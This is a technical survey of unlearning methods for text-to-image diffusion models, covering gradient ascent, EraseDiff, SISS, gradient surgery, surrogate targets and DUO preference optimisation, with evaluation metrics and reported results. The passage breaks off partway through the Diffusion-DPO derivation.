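# Instance-Level and Concept-Level Unlearning in Image Generators: Gradient Ascent, Preference Optimisation and Representation Suppression

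## What an image generator learns and what there is to remove

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Developers train such models on very large collections of captioned images from the web, which include pornography, graphic violence, private photographs and copyrighted art. The finished model can produce the same kinds of pictures. Retraining it on a cleaned collection is expensive, so researchers work on machine unlearning, which means changing a finished model so that it stops producing particular content.

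The methods fall into two broad groups. Instance-level unlearning trains the model away from a set of example images. Concept-level unlearning targets either the prompt for the unwanted content or the numbers inside the network that represent that content.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most of the models in this literature are diffusion models. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the basic recipe. Take a training image x₀ and an equally large grid of random noise ε, and mix them:

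xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The step number t runs from 1 to 1,000, and aₜ shrinks as t grows. At t = 1 the picture is almost clean; at t = 1,000 almost nothing of it remains. The network receives the mixture and the step number and predicts the noise. Training lowers the squared error between the prediction ε̂ and the true noise, averaged over images, steps and random draws:

L = average of ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖²

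Nothing in this loss mentions bodies, faces or brushwork. The network picks up such things because they help it tell picture from noise.

To generate an image, the software starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. At each step the network predicts the noise, and the sampler removes part of it, adds a little fresh noise and passes the result to the next step. A random seed sets the starting noise, so the same prompt normally gives different pictures with different seeds. *Unlearning at the Starting Line* (2026) describes how a supposedly removed concept can come back from some starting noises and not from others, so a test with fixed noise can miss failures.

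Doing all this on full-size images takes a lot of computing. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a smaller array (the latent, z) and expand it again. Their diffusion model adds and removes noise only in the latent. Stable Diffusion, the openly released model used in most unlearning research, follows this design.

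The prompt enters through a text encoder, a language network that turns the words into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the encoder of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. With c for the encoded prompt, the loss becomes

L = average of ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖²

The text vectors reach the picture through cross-attention layers in the U-Net, the network that predicts the noise. Each location in the half-finished picture supplies a query vector Q, and each token supplies a key K and a value V. The layer computes

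softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where d is the length of the vectors. The softmax turns the match between a location's query and all the keys into weights that sum to one, and the location receives the weighted average of the values. Keys therefore govern where a word takes effect, and values govern what it contributes. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uni-AdaVD*, illustrated this on the newer model FLUX with prompts for a cat and a dog: swapping the values changed the animal, while swapping the keys changed little. An engineer can exploit this and change what the word "naked" does in these layers while leaving alone the parts of the network that draw skin. Whether such an edit destroys the concept or only closes one road to it is a dispute of its own.

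Classifier-free guidance makes the prompt count for more. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, dropped the caption at random during training, so that one network learned to predict noise both with a prompt and without one. At generation time they combined the two predictions:

ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε̂(zₜ, c) − w · ε̂(zₜ, ∅)

Here ∅ is the empty prompt and w is the strength of guidance. A larger w gives better-looking pictures that vary less. The difference between the two predictions points towards whatever the prompt describes, and several concept-level methods reverse this direction.

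### Why lower error roughly means higher likelihood

Gradient ascent and preference optimisation, the two main instance-level methods, both aim to make certain images less likely. A diffusion model assigns a probability to every image, but that probability is a sum over all the noisy paths that could end in the image. Training cannot work with this sum directly, so it uses a bound instead. Ho and colleagues started from an upper bound on the image's negative log-likelihood, −log p(x₀), and showed that its main terms reduce to the squared error in the predicted noise, multiplied by a weight that depends on the step.

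They then dropped the weights because doing so improved the pictures. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs, the unweighted loss cut the FID (an image-quality score on which lower is better) from 13.51 to 3.17, while the bound on the likelihood got slightly worse. Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, later showed that all the common diffusion losses are weighted sums of likelihood bounds at different noise levels. If the weight never falls as the noise grows, the loss equals the bound for images with some Gaussian noise added. The popular noise-prediction loss with a "cosine" noise schedule doesn't meet that condition, so its link to likelihood is looser. The theory also covers latent models, but there the likelihood is that of the compressed image, not the pixels.

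Lowering the error lowers an upper bound on −log p, which guarantees the image a minimum likelihood. Raising the error for unlearning only raises that bound, which does not by itself force the likelihood down. In practice, the likelihood does seem to fall. *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a model of celebrity faces, gradient ascent on one face raised that face's negative log-likelihood from 1.257 to 6.844, averaged over six faces.

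### One photograph and a whole category

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, prompted Stable Diffusion with the name of the American evangelist Ann Graham Lotz. The model returned a near-exact copy of her Wikipedia portrait, which was in its training set. The two pictures were 0.031 apart on a distance scale from 0 to 1. To find such cases, the researchers generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated training images. If ten or more of the 500 were nearly identical despite different seeds, they counted the picture as memorised. They recovered over a hundred near-identical copies of training images from Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen combined.

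The Lotz portrait is an instance, a particular image, or image and caption, that the model should no longer reproduce or be shaped by. Nudity, violence and a painter's style are concepts, categories of content that many different images can show. A model can generate images of a concept without storing any particular picture of it. When Nasr and colleagues prompted a model for a photograph of Barack Obama, the result was clearly recognisable, but even the four nearest training images were more than 0.3 away from it. Unlearning any single photograph of him would presumably have changed little.

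Concepts and individual images also take shape at different stages of generation. *Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning* (Park and Park, 2025) combines several earlier analyses of the denoising process. Above roughly step 750, noise dominates, and runs for different classes of content are still hard to tell apart. Below that point, the runs separate by subject. Below roughly step 250, each run settles on an individual image, and only fine detail remains to be added. The boundaries vary between studies and between prompts.

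We can test whether a picture copies an instance by measuring the distance between them and comparing it with a threshold. No such test exists for a concept, so people have to decide what it includes. Park, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*, found "violence" too varied to remove all at once. They split it into blood, suffering, guns and horror, trained a separate small add-on to the network for each, and merged the four add-ons.

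### What should go, and what drives the training

Writers on unlearning often confuse what the model should forget, which may be particular images or a category, with what supplies the training signal, which may be images or prompts and internal features. The two can be of different kinds. Someone who runs gradient ascent on a thousand nude photographs uses instances as the signal, but wants to remove the concept rather than those particular photographs. The reverse also occurs. Alberti and colleagues mention work that adjusts the prompt to stop a model from copying a memorised image.

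The names in use hide this, because they answer different questions.

| Name | Used by | Question it answers | Meaning | Corresponding term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data unlearning | Alberti and colleagues | What should go? | Particular training images | The target is an instance |
| Concept unlearning | Alberti and colleagues | What should go? | A category of content | The target is a concept |
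| Image-based unlearning | Park and colleagues | What drives the training? | Example images | Instance-level unlearning |
| Prompt-based unlearning | Park and colleagues | What drives the training? | The concept's prompt | Concept-level unlearning, which also includes work on internal features |

DUO, the method of Park and colleagues, shows why one label is not enough. It is concept unlearning because it aims to remove nudity or violence, and it is also image-based because it trains on pairs of unsafe and safe images.

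When the target is a concept, example images and prompts both specify it imperfectly. Park and colleagues give the example of a picture of a nude woman in a forest. A model trained to move away from this picture may lose the ability to generate women and forests as well as nudity, since nothing in the picture marks which part is unwanted. Training on prompts can remove too little. After training against the word "nudity", related words such as "naked" or "erotic" may still work, and nobody can list them all. Much of the later argument between the two camps is about which signal is less inaccurate and whether its errors can be corrected.

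### A reference point for images, none for concepts

Data unlearning has a clear ideal, which is the model that training from scratch without the images in question would have produced. Alberti and colleagues call this the gold standard. An unlearned model can meet this standard and still generate something like a deleted image, provided that it could have learned to do so from the remaining data.

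Alberti and colleagues tested unlearning on a model small enough to retrain for comparison. They trained it on handwritten digits, with one picture of a T-shirt mixed in as 1% of the data. The model drew the T-shirt in 0.74% of its samples, and the T-shirt's negative log-likelihood was 1.00. A second model, trained without the T-shirt, never drew it, and the negative log-likelihood was 6.17. An unlearning method they developed also brought the rate to zero, but it raised the negative log-likelihood to 8.09. Higher values are marked as better in their table, but 8.09 is an overshoot, because the T-shirt has become less likely than it is under a model that was never trained on it. They could detect this only by comparing against the retrained model. The same comparison for Stable Diffusion would require repeating the original training, so researchers working on large models mostly lack this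 reference point and count memorised copies instead.

For concept unlearning, a retrained model cannot define success even in principle, because a model retrained without nude images might still assemble nudity from other training images. It is also unclear whether a model without the concept should respond to a request for it with a clothed person, an empty room or static. Alberti and colleagues cite an experiment in which Heng and Soh removed the digit 0 from a digit generator by training it to produce random pixels when asked for a 0. Alberti and colleagues object that the generator should have drawn one of the other digits. Both answers are defensible, and retraining cannot settle which is right.

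### How researchers measure removal

Without a model to compare against, researchers generate many pictures and score them. The main measure for unsafe content is the defence success rate, the share of test generations in which a detector does not find the unwanted content. Some studies instead report the attack success rate, the share in which it does. For nudity, Park and colleagues used NudeNet, an open-source detector, and counted a picture as nude if it triggered any of four labels for exposed breasts, genitals or anus. For violence, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether each picture might be offensive, insulting or threatening, or might cause anxiety, criteria that cover much more than violence.

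The rate depends on the detector and its settings. *Differential Vector Erasure* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also used NudeNet, but counted exposed body parts at a confidence threshold of 0.6, so its figures and those of Park and colleagues do not measure quite the same thing. The rate also does not distinguish harmless pictures from ruined ones. When Park and colleagues attacked their own model using a method with access to its weights, the pictures came out completely corrupted, and any such picture in which the detector finds no nudity counts as a successful defence.

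For objects and painting styles, researchers use an image classifier instead of the detector. If someone has removed "dog" from the model, the classifier should rarely recognise dogs in pictures made from dog prompts but still recognise cats in pictures made from cat prompts. Zhang and colleagues report both results, as unlearning accuracy and in-domain retain accuracy. The second measures retention, meaning how well the model still produces everything else.

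Three further scores of retention recur throughout the literature:

- CLIP score measures how well a picture fits its prompt. CLIP turns both into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, usually multiplied by 100. Higher is better.
- FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares a whole set of generated pictures with a set of real photographs. An image-recognition network extracts features from both sets, a Gaussian distribution summarises each, and the score is the distance between the two Gaussians. Lower is better.
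- LPIPS compares two individual pictures through the inner layers of a vision network and approximates how different they look to a person. Zero means no difference.

Park and colleagues measured FID and CLIP score using 30,000 captions from MS COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 had an FID of 13.52 and a CLIP score of 30.95. They also ran the original and unlearned models from the same noise, measured the LPIPS distance between their images, and reported one minus that distance as "prior preservation".

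LPIPS complements FID because FID measures closeness to real photographs, which can improve even as the model changes. In Alberti and colleagues' celebrity-face experiment, a little more training on the faces to be kept improved FID from 30.3 to 19.6, well below the original model's score. An unlearned model with a good FID may therefore still have lost the ability to generate particular things, especially those that are rare in everyday photographs.

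Single-image unlearning needs its own test. Alberti and colleagues added noise to a face up to step 250, let the model restore it, and compared the result with the original face using SSCD, a similarity score for detecting copied images. The original model scored 0.87. Park and Park note that this test suits models without prompts. For a model with prompts, the test has to start from pure noise and use the caption, because memorisation in these models works largely through the text.

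### Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the common test model

Studies use different prompts, detectors and settings, so their results are hard to compare. To address this, Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026), in *eval-unlearn*, built a shared test bench with twelve unlearning methods and nine measures. Eleven of the methods run on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the other on a closely related model. The paper leaves support for later versions to future work. Park and colleagues also used version 1.4 to compare DUO with prompt-based methods.

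That model dates from 2022 and has 890 million parameters. FLUX, a current model, has 12 billion, according to *EraseAnything++* (2026), which describes a general move away from U-Nets and noise prediction. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 use transformers trained with flow matching, in which the network predicts x₁ − x₀, the direction from the clean image x₀ to the noise x₁. Generation follows that direction in reverse.

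These changes remove some of the parts that older methods edit. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that transformer-based models have no separate cross-attention layers. Text and image tokens share one joint attention operation, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that many methods for U-Nets cannot be applied to these models directly. The text encoder matters as well. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, Zhou and colleagues could suppress "Snoopy" by blanking the values of the words in the prompt, and "nudity" by blanking those of the end-of-text tokens, where CLIP gathers the overall meaning. Neither approach worked reliably in FLUX, which also uses T5, an encoder that spreads meaning over the whole sentence. Methods can be adapted, and *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* reports strong results on FLUX. But a success on version 1.4 is evidence about a U-Net with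 a CLIP encoder, and the experiment has to be repeated on newer models to show that the method works there.

Methods that act through the training loss are more likely to carry over to the newer flow-matching models. Kingma and Gao found that the common straight-line form of flow matching meets the condition under which the loss equals a likelihood bound on noised images. In this respect, the error on an image is a better guide to its likelihood in these models than in models trained with the noise-prediction loss and the cosine schedule.

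## Gradient ascent on the unwanted images

Gradient ascent, also known as NegGrad, runs training in reverse on the training images that lead a generator to produce unwanted pictures. It changes the network's weights so that the error on those images rises.

Supporters of gradient ascent point out that it doesn't need a name for the thing to be removed. European privacy law gives people a right to have their personal data deleted, and a request to delete a photograph identifies a file rather than a word. Some models, such as the celebrity-face generator that Alberti and colleagues used, take no prompt at all. Even when a model does take prompts, developers using ascent don't have to choose what it should produce instead. *Unlearning the Unpromptable* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds the commercial argument that image services already screen out bad prompts, so providers also need a remedy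 for bad pictures that come from innocent ones.

In a text-to-image model, the error depends on the caption as well as the image, so raising it for one caption need not raise it for all the others. Supporters of gradient ascent also expect that once an image has become unlikely, no wording of the prompt will bring it back, but the loss alone doesn't guarantee this.

### Why the error never stops growing

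Write F for the forget set, the images to be unlearned. Gradient ascent uses the ordinary training loss on these images,

L_F = average of ‖ε − ε̂(fₜ, t)‖² over the images f in F,

and moves the weights θ uphill:

θ ← θ + η · g_F

Here g_F is the gradient of L_F, the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η is the step size.

Suppose the network's prediction is off by a single number e. The loss is e² and its gradient is 2e. With a step size of 0.1, one ascent step turns e into e + 0.1 · 2e, or 1.2e. An error of 0.1 becomes 0.12, then 0.144, and reaches about 3.8 after 20 steps. Ordinary training by gradient descent would multiply the same error by 0.8 at each step, reducing it to about 0.001 after 20 steps. Because the gradient grows with the error, descent slows down as the error approaches zero, while ascent keeps speeding up and never stops, since squared error has no maximum.

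An error of 3.8 is also much larger than that of a network that always output zero, which would typically be off by about 1 because the noise has a standard deviation of 1 at each pixel. To be off by 3.8, a network has to predict noise that is far too large, and Alberti and colleagues describe this growth in the predicted noise as the method's characteristic failure. In their face model, 60 steps of ascent on one face raised the FID from 30.3 to 334.3. In their digit model, 100 steps against the stray T-shirt cut the Inception Score, a quality measure on which higher is better, from 9.6 to 1.3.

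Stopping early is of limited help. When Lee and colleagues ran ascent on a single face for only 10 steps, the FID between the new outputs and the original model's reached 223.5.

### Why other pictures suffer

An image generator uses the same weights to draw the unwanted face and every other face. *UNO* (Mandal and Gottwald, 2025) describes the resulting problem using two gradients: g_F, computed on the forget set, and g_R, computed on the retain set. If the two point partly in the same direction, a step that raises the error on the forget set also raises it on the retain set.

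Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Forget the Token and Pixel*, examined the damage that gradient ascent does within the unwanted image. In a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, ascent raises the error on the background as well as on the fish. They measured the error separately on the pixels that show the target and on the rest, and converted each into a score that falls as the error grows. They called the target's score "conceptual knowledge" and the other "natural knowledge". Both scores collapsed during ascent on Stable Diffusion.

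Their remedy uses a segmentation model to outline the target, then applies ascent inside the outline and ordinary training outside it. At first the fish lost its colour and texture but kept its shape, probably because the training outside the outline preserved the boundary. Enlarging the outline slightly removed the shape as well. Li and colleagues tested the method on tench, Elon Musk, Hello Kitty and Facebook. On other content, plain ascent gave an FID of 315 to 461, compared with 53 to 79 for the masked version. The masked version needed only four or five images and about 20 steps. A classifier found the target in none of the pictures from either method, so that measure alone does not distinguish them.

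The diagnosis is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. "Natural knowledge" is defined by the error on the same pixels where ascent raises the error, so natural knowledge was bound to fall. The masked version also adds ordinary training, which might have helped without any mask, and the image experiments don't compare it with ascent plus ordinary training on other pictures. The method also needs a target with an outline, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may not work for Van Gogh's style, which fills the whole canvas.

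### Naive deletion

The gentlest fix drops gradient ascent and continues ordinary training on the retain set. Alberti and colleagues call this naive deletion. It avoids damaging the model, but the model forgets slowly because the loss doesn't directly penalise it for reproducing the deleted image. After 60 steps on the face model, the similarity between the deleted face and the model's reconstruction of it was 0.87, the same as before.

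On the digit model, 300 steps cut the share of T-shirts among generated images from 0.74% to 0.04%. But the model still assigned the T-shirt nearly the same likelihood as before. Its negative log-likelihood rose only from 1.00 to 1.19, compared with 6.17 for the retrained model.

Mandal and Gottwald alternated one step of ascent on the forget set with one step of descent on the retain set, but their small digit generator still collapsed.

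### EraseDiff's random targets

Wu, Le and colleagues, in *Erasing Undesirable Influence in Diffusion Models*, replaced the runaway objective with one that has a minimum. Their method, EraseDiff, trains the network on the forget images to predict a grid u of unrelated random numbers between 0 and 1 instead of the noise actually present:

L_F = average of ‖u − ε̂(fₜ, t)‖²

The network cannot predict u, so it minimises its average error by outputting the mean of u, 0.5, at every pixel. Once it does, training no longer pushes its predictions further. For models conditioned on classes or prompts, a second version uses the network's prediction for a different class as the target.

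The forgetting loss still has to share the weights with the retain loss L_R. When Wu and colleagues simply added the two, updates that agreed with one gradient tended to oppose the other. They therefore posed a two-level problem: among the weights that minimise L_F, find those with the lowest L_R. EraseDiff approximates the solution by repeating three steps:

1. Copy the current weights and train the copy on L_F alone for a few steps, to estimate how low L_F can go.
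2. Compute the gap G between L_F at the current weights and L_F at the copy.
3. Update the real weights by θ ← θ − η(∇L_R + λ∇G), where λ = max{0, η − (∇G · ∇L_R) / ‖∇G‖²}.

The multiplier λ balances retention against closing the gap. If a step on the retain loss already closes the gap fast enough, λ is zero and the update is just that step. If the step would widen the gap, the dot product is negative and λ increases to compensate.

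Wu and colleagues tested this by removing aeroplanes from a model of ten labelled classes. The random-target version reached an FID of 7.61, against 9.63 for the original model and 76.73 for plain ascent, although its pictures were somewhat less varied. A classifier still identified an aeroplane in 22% of the pictures made for that label. The method did much worse on single faces, where Alberti and colleagues measured an FID of 117.8. A likely reason is that the network can use class labels to learn when the random target applies, whereas the face model has no labels, so the distortion spreads to faces in general.

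### SISS: subtracting the forget set

Alberti and colleagues started from naive deletion and found gradient ascent already inside it. Let the full training set have n images, of which k are in the forget set. The average loss over the other n − k images equals the total over all images minus the total over the forget set, divided by n − k:

L_R = n/(n − k) · L_all − k/(n − k) · L_F

The minus sign means that training on the remaining images includes a little ascent on the forgotten ones. For one face among the 30,000 in the CelebA-HQ dataset, the weight on that term is 1/29,999, which helps explain why naive deletion is so slow. Alberti and colleagues multiplied the forget term by 1 + s, where s is a positive number that they call the superfactor. The loss then becomes

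L_R − s · k/(n − k) · L_F

so s sets how much ascent the training adds to naive deletion.

Computing both terms normally takes two passes through the network, one on a noisy training image x and one on a noisy forget image f. SISS, short for Subtracted Importance Sampled Scores, makes do with one. It draws a single noisy image m, which comes from f with probability λ and from x otherwise. (This λ has nothing to do with EraseDiff's multiplier.) For either source, one can work out the noise that would have produced m. For x it is

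(m − √aₜ · x) / √(1 − aₜ)

and the formula for f is the same with f in place of x. The loss compares the network's single prediction with both answers and weights the two squared errors by

w_x = q(m|x) / [(1 − λ) · q(m|x) + λ · q(m|f)]

w_f = q(m|f) / [(1 − λ) · q(m|x) + λ · q(m|f)]

where q(m|x) is the probability density of reaching m by adding noise to x. These weights correct for the shared draw, so the average loss is the same for every λ strictly between 0 and 1.

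In practice, however, a noisy version of one picture is almost never a plausible noisy version of another, except under heavy noise. With λ = 0, w_f is therefore nearly always zero and the method acts like naive deletion. With λ = 1, the forget term dominates and the method acts like plain ascent. At λ = 0.5, both terms contribute, and neither weight can exceed 2.

The subtracted term could still grow uncontrollably, so Alberti and colleagues adjusted s during training to keep the forget gradient about 10% as long as the retain gradient. They proved that, with small enough steps, the retain loss then keeps falling. They acknowledge that no theory shows the added term will produce forgetting, and the evidence that it does is experimental.

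They unlearned six celebrity faces separately, with 60 training steps each, and averaged the results. Similarity is the SSCD score for the restored face.

| Method | FID (lower is better) | Similarity to the deleted face |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.3 | 0.87 |
| Naive deletion | 19.6 | 0.87 |
| SISS, λ = 0.5 | 25.1 | 0.36 |
| SISS with two passes | 20.1 | 0.32 |
| EraseDiff | 117.8 | 0.19 |
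| SISS, λ = 1 | 327.8 | 0.02 |
| Gradient ascent | 334.3 | 0.02 |

The most damaged models had the lowest similarity scores. Static does not resemble any face, so a score of 0.02 is not evidence of precise forgetting. Only the two balanced versions of SISS cut the similarity by more than half while keeping the faces intact. The two-pass version was slightly better on both measures, so the sampling scheme saves computation but does not improve the result. Image quality also held up when SISS unlearned 50 faces one after another, with a final FID of 20.3.

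Alberti and colleagues then turned to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 45 prompts that make it reproduce a training image. SISS needs images to keep as well as images to forget, but each prompt had only one training image, so they generated 128 pictures per prompt and automatically sorted them into copies and non-copies. Many prompts produced only copies, so they first edited the wording by hand until other pictures appeared; for a caption about a young hippo, adding two stray apostrophes was enough.

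Alberti and colleagues counted a run as a success if none of 16 new pictures was a copy and image quality stayed above a set threshold throughout. SISS succeeded on nearly 90% of the prompts. The forgetting also carried over from the edited prompts to the originals more often than it did with EraseDiff or naive deletion. This is some evidence that forgetting spreads across prompts, but only between near-identical wordings. Alberti and colleagues note that the hand editing is hard to automate, and that unlearning a copyrighted image this way means training on it again, which may be a legal problem.

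### Gradients that pull against each other

SISS limits the length of the forget gradient. Gradient surgery changes its direction, by removing the part that would disturb the retain set:

g_F′ = g_F − (g_R · g_F / g_R · g_R) · g_R

If g_R is (1, 0) and g_F is (0.6, 0.8), an ascent step along g_F also raises the retain loss. Surgery removes the 0.6 and leaves (0, 0.8), which is at a right angle to g_R. An infinitely small step in that direction leaves the retain loss unchanged. Real steps are larger, and Mandal and Gottwald found that surgery can still wreck a model unless the step size is carefully tuned.

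They proposed a more stable version that descends on the retain loss after removing the component of g_R along g_F. Their main method, UNO, adds a penalty to the retain loss, proportional to the squared cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The penalty pushes the weights towards a region where retaining and forgetting interfere less. On a small face generator, surgery cut the share of male faces from 29% to about 4% after 659 steps, while UNO got it below 2% within about five steps.

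Patel and Qiu, in *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining*, avoid explicit projection. Their method takes a trial step of size α on the retain loss, measures the forgetting loss at the new position, and minimises that together with the original retain loss. Expanding the result for small α gives

L_R + L_F − α(∇L_R · ∇L_F)

where L_F is now a forgetting loss to be minimised. The last term lowers the total when the gradients agree, so training drifts towards weights where a single step can serve both aims. In image classifiers asked to forget a random 10% of CIFAR-10, the unlearned model differed from a retrained one by 0.89 percentage points on average over four measures, against 1.62 for the best rival.

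How much gradient surgery contributes depends on the rest of the method. When Lee and colleagues removed it from theirs, the FID against the original model's outputs rose only from 7.65 to 7.68. Their forgetting target is mild, which may leave little conflict for surgery to resolve.

### Choosing noise levels and frequencies

All these methods raise or redirect the error at every noise level. Park and Park restricted the forgetting to certain steps. For models without prompts, they used steps 250 to 750, where individual faces emerge. For Stable Diffusion, they used steps 750 to 1,000, where the gap between the predictions with and without a memorised prompt peaks. The text has therefore already steered the image towards the copy before any detail is visible.

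They also filtered the error by spatial frequency. Low frequencies correspond to coarse shapes, and high frequencies correspond to fine texture and grain. Removing the high frequencies from the forgetting loss keeps training from teaching the network to produce grain.

Neither restriction fixed plain ascent, whose FID rose from 360 to 375. Adding them to SISS barely changed the FID (about 23.5) or the similarity to the deleted face (about 0.34), but the image that replaced the face scored higher on an automatic measure of visual appeal, rising from 4.09 to 5.52. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the restricted version also forgot memorised images faster and more often. The gains were smaller on the transformer-based Stable Diffusion 3.

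A poor replacement harms privacy because it reveals that somebody asked for a deletion. Park and Park checked for this with a membership test, which uses a model's error on an image to guess whether the image was in its training set. In the original model, images held out of training had 1.32 times the error of training images. After SISS, the deleted faces had 108 times the error of training images, and the restrictions reduced this to less than 6 times. A model that had never seen the faces should treat them like any other unfamiliar image, so even the reduced ratio is too high.

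### Pictures that no prompt can specify

When Lee and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 3 for an Irish flag, it usually drew one correctly but sometimes got it wrong. Blocking the prompt would also block the correct flags, and no wording picks out only the wrong ones. Cases like this are the strongest argument for using images rather than prompts to specify what a model should unlearn.

Their method pairs each unwanted picture f with an edited copy s, called a surrogate. For a face, an editing program changes the identity and keeps the pose and background. For a flag, a person repaints the wrong parts. The network then learns to predict the noise that would lead from the noisy unwanted picture to the surrogate:

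ε′ = (fₜ − √aₜ · s) / √(1 − aₜ)

Substituting the formula for fₜ gives

ε′ = ε + √(aₜ / (1 − aₜ)) · (f − s)

The new target differs from the true noise only where the two pictures differ. If the edit leaves the background alone, training doesn't push the model to change its output there. The target is also fixed, so the error can level off. The correction becomes very large at low noise, where aₜ is close to 1, but the method gives forgetting almost no weight at those steps. In the face experiments, the weight on forgetting rises from near zero at the first step to 5% at step 1,000.

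On single faces, all the methods that Lee and colleagues compared brought the similarity below 0.4, their threshold for forgetting. The FID against the original model's outputs was 9.8 for the surrogate method, 15.7 for SISS and 80.7 for EraseDiff. Using a random face from the retain set instead of the edited copy also gave 15.7, so the careful edit accounts for the advantage over SISS. After four faces in a row, random surrogates scored better on this FID (13.9 against 17.5), but edited ones better preserved the structure of other images. For the flags, Lee and colleagues show only example pictures and do not report how often a wrong flag returned.

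Lee and colleagues also defend surrogates theoretically, showing that in a simple regression model, replacing a data point with a similar one can move the fitted line less than deleting the point and refitting. They count this in the method's favour because it preserves more of the original model. But refitting without the point is the gold standard for data deletion, and a line that moves less may still reflect some of the point's influence. The result supports surrogates as a quick fix for bad outputs, which is how Lee and colleagues describe them, but it doesn't show that they satisfy a legal demand to delete data.

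### Forgetting an image is not forgetting its kind

Most of the successes with single faces and memorised prompts involve forgetting chosen images. Park and Park tested whether unlearning also affects similar images. For each face that SISS had removed, they took the five most similar faces in the dataset and measured how well the model could still restore them. The average similarity was 0.8817 before unlearning and 0.8812 after.

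This result is ideal for a deletion request, because one person's photograph is gone and similar images are unaffected. If the unwanted content is nudity, it is a failure, because the model can still produce every similar image. A method could therefore pass all the tests in the table above and leave a concept fully intact. Running ascent on many examples of a concept is a different experiment.

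## Preference optimisation on pairs of unsafe and safe images

Preference optimisation uses pairs of images to remove a whole category of content. Each pair contains an unsafe image and a safe one that otherwise resembles it. Training makes the safe image more likely relative to the unsafe one.

Gradient ascent on a picture of a nude woman in a forest does not specify that the model should unlearn the nudity rather than the woman or the trees. Pairing the picture with one of a dressed woman in a similar forest shows which part to remove. Training pushes the model away from the first picture and towards the second. The two pushes roughly cancel on the features that the pictures share, so the net effect is mainly to push the model away from nudity.

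Park and colleagues also argue against unlearning through prompts. A model trained against the word "nudity" learns to act as though it had received a harmless prompt, but it may still be able to draw nude bodies. They expect the wording of the prompt to matter less if training changes how the model draws bodies.

### How DUO makes its pairs

Their method, DUO (Direct Unlearning Optimization), needs no photographs, because the image generator draws both pictures. For nudity, the procedure is as follows:

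1. Generate an unsafe picture from the prompt "naked".
2. Add noise to it up to step 750 of 1,000, which leaves little more than the broad layout.
3. Remove the noise again with "dressed" as the prompt and "naked" as a negative prompt. The negative prompt replaces the empty prompt in the guidance formula, so each step moves towards "dressed" and away from "naked".
4. Check both pictures with the NudeNet detector, and regenerate them if the unsafe one shows no nudity or the safe one does.
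5. Train on the pair, while holding the model's output fixed at pure noise.

Steps 2 and 3 are an existing editing technique called SDEdit. Park and colleagues also tried generating the safe picture from scratch with a safe word in the prompt, but this often changed unrelated parts of the scene.

They made 256 pairs for nudity. For violence they made 64 pairs for each of four prompts, matching "a man, bleeding", for example, with "a man, in comfort". When they varied the number of nudity pairs from 1 to 1,024, results improved up to 64 pairs and barely changed after that.

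DUO still depends partly on words. A one-word prompt and a detector determine what the unsafe images show, so kinds of nudity that "naked" seldom produces will be scarce in the training set. The pairs are also imperfectly matched, because so little of the original remains at step 750 that the model redraws most of the image and may change faces or lighting along with the clothes. Random differences should average out over many pairs, but a consistent one, such as dressed people tending to appear indoors, would push the model in the same direction every time.

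### From preferences to a loss

DUO trains on its pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that came from language models. Bram Wallace and colleagues adapted it to image generators as Diffusion-DPO. The derivation starts with a reward r(x), a number that is higher for more desirable pictures. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, turns the rewards of a safe picture x⁺ and an unsafe picture x⁻ into a probability that the safe one wins:

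P(x⁺ beats x⁻) = σ(r(x⁺) − r(x⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is called the sigmoid. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88.

Now suppose that we knew the reward and wanted a model p that scores well on it without straying far from the original model p_ref. We would maximise

(average of r(x) over pictures x drawn from p) − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(p(x) / p_ref(x)) over pictures drawn from p. It is zero only when the two models agree, and β sets the price of departing from the original. The best possible model is

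p*(x) = p_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute p* into the objective, which then becomes

−β · KL(p ‖ p*) + β log Z

The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first reaches its maximum of zero when p equals p*. The ideal unlearned model therefore multiplies each image's original probability by exp(reward/β) and renormalises. If an unsafe image's reward is 3β below that of its paired safe image, its probability relative to the safe image falls by a factor of about 20.

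In practice nobody needs to know the reward. Solving the last formula for r gives

r(x) = β log(p*(x) / p_ref(x)) + β log Z

When we put this into the Bradley-Terry model, the two Z terms cancel. Replacing p* with the model in training gives a loss that involves only that model, the original and the pairs:

L_DPO = −average of log σ(β log(p(x⁺) / p_ref(x⁺)) − β log(p(x⁻) / p_ref(x⁻)))

A diffusion model's p(x) is too expensive to compute. Diffusion-DPO therefore compares whole denoising paths, and it approximates the model's own paths by adding noise to the finished picture. It also moves the average over paths outside the logarithm, which turns the loss into an upper bound on itself. Each log ratio then reduces to a difference between squared errors. For the safe picture, define

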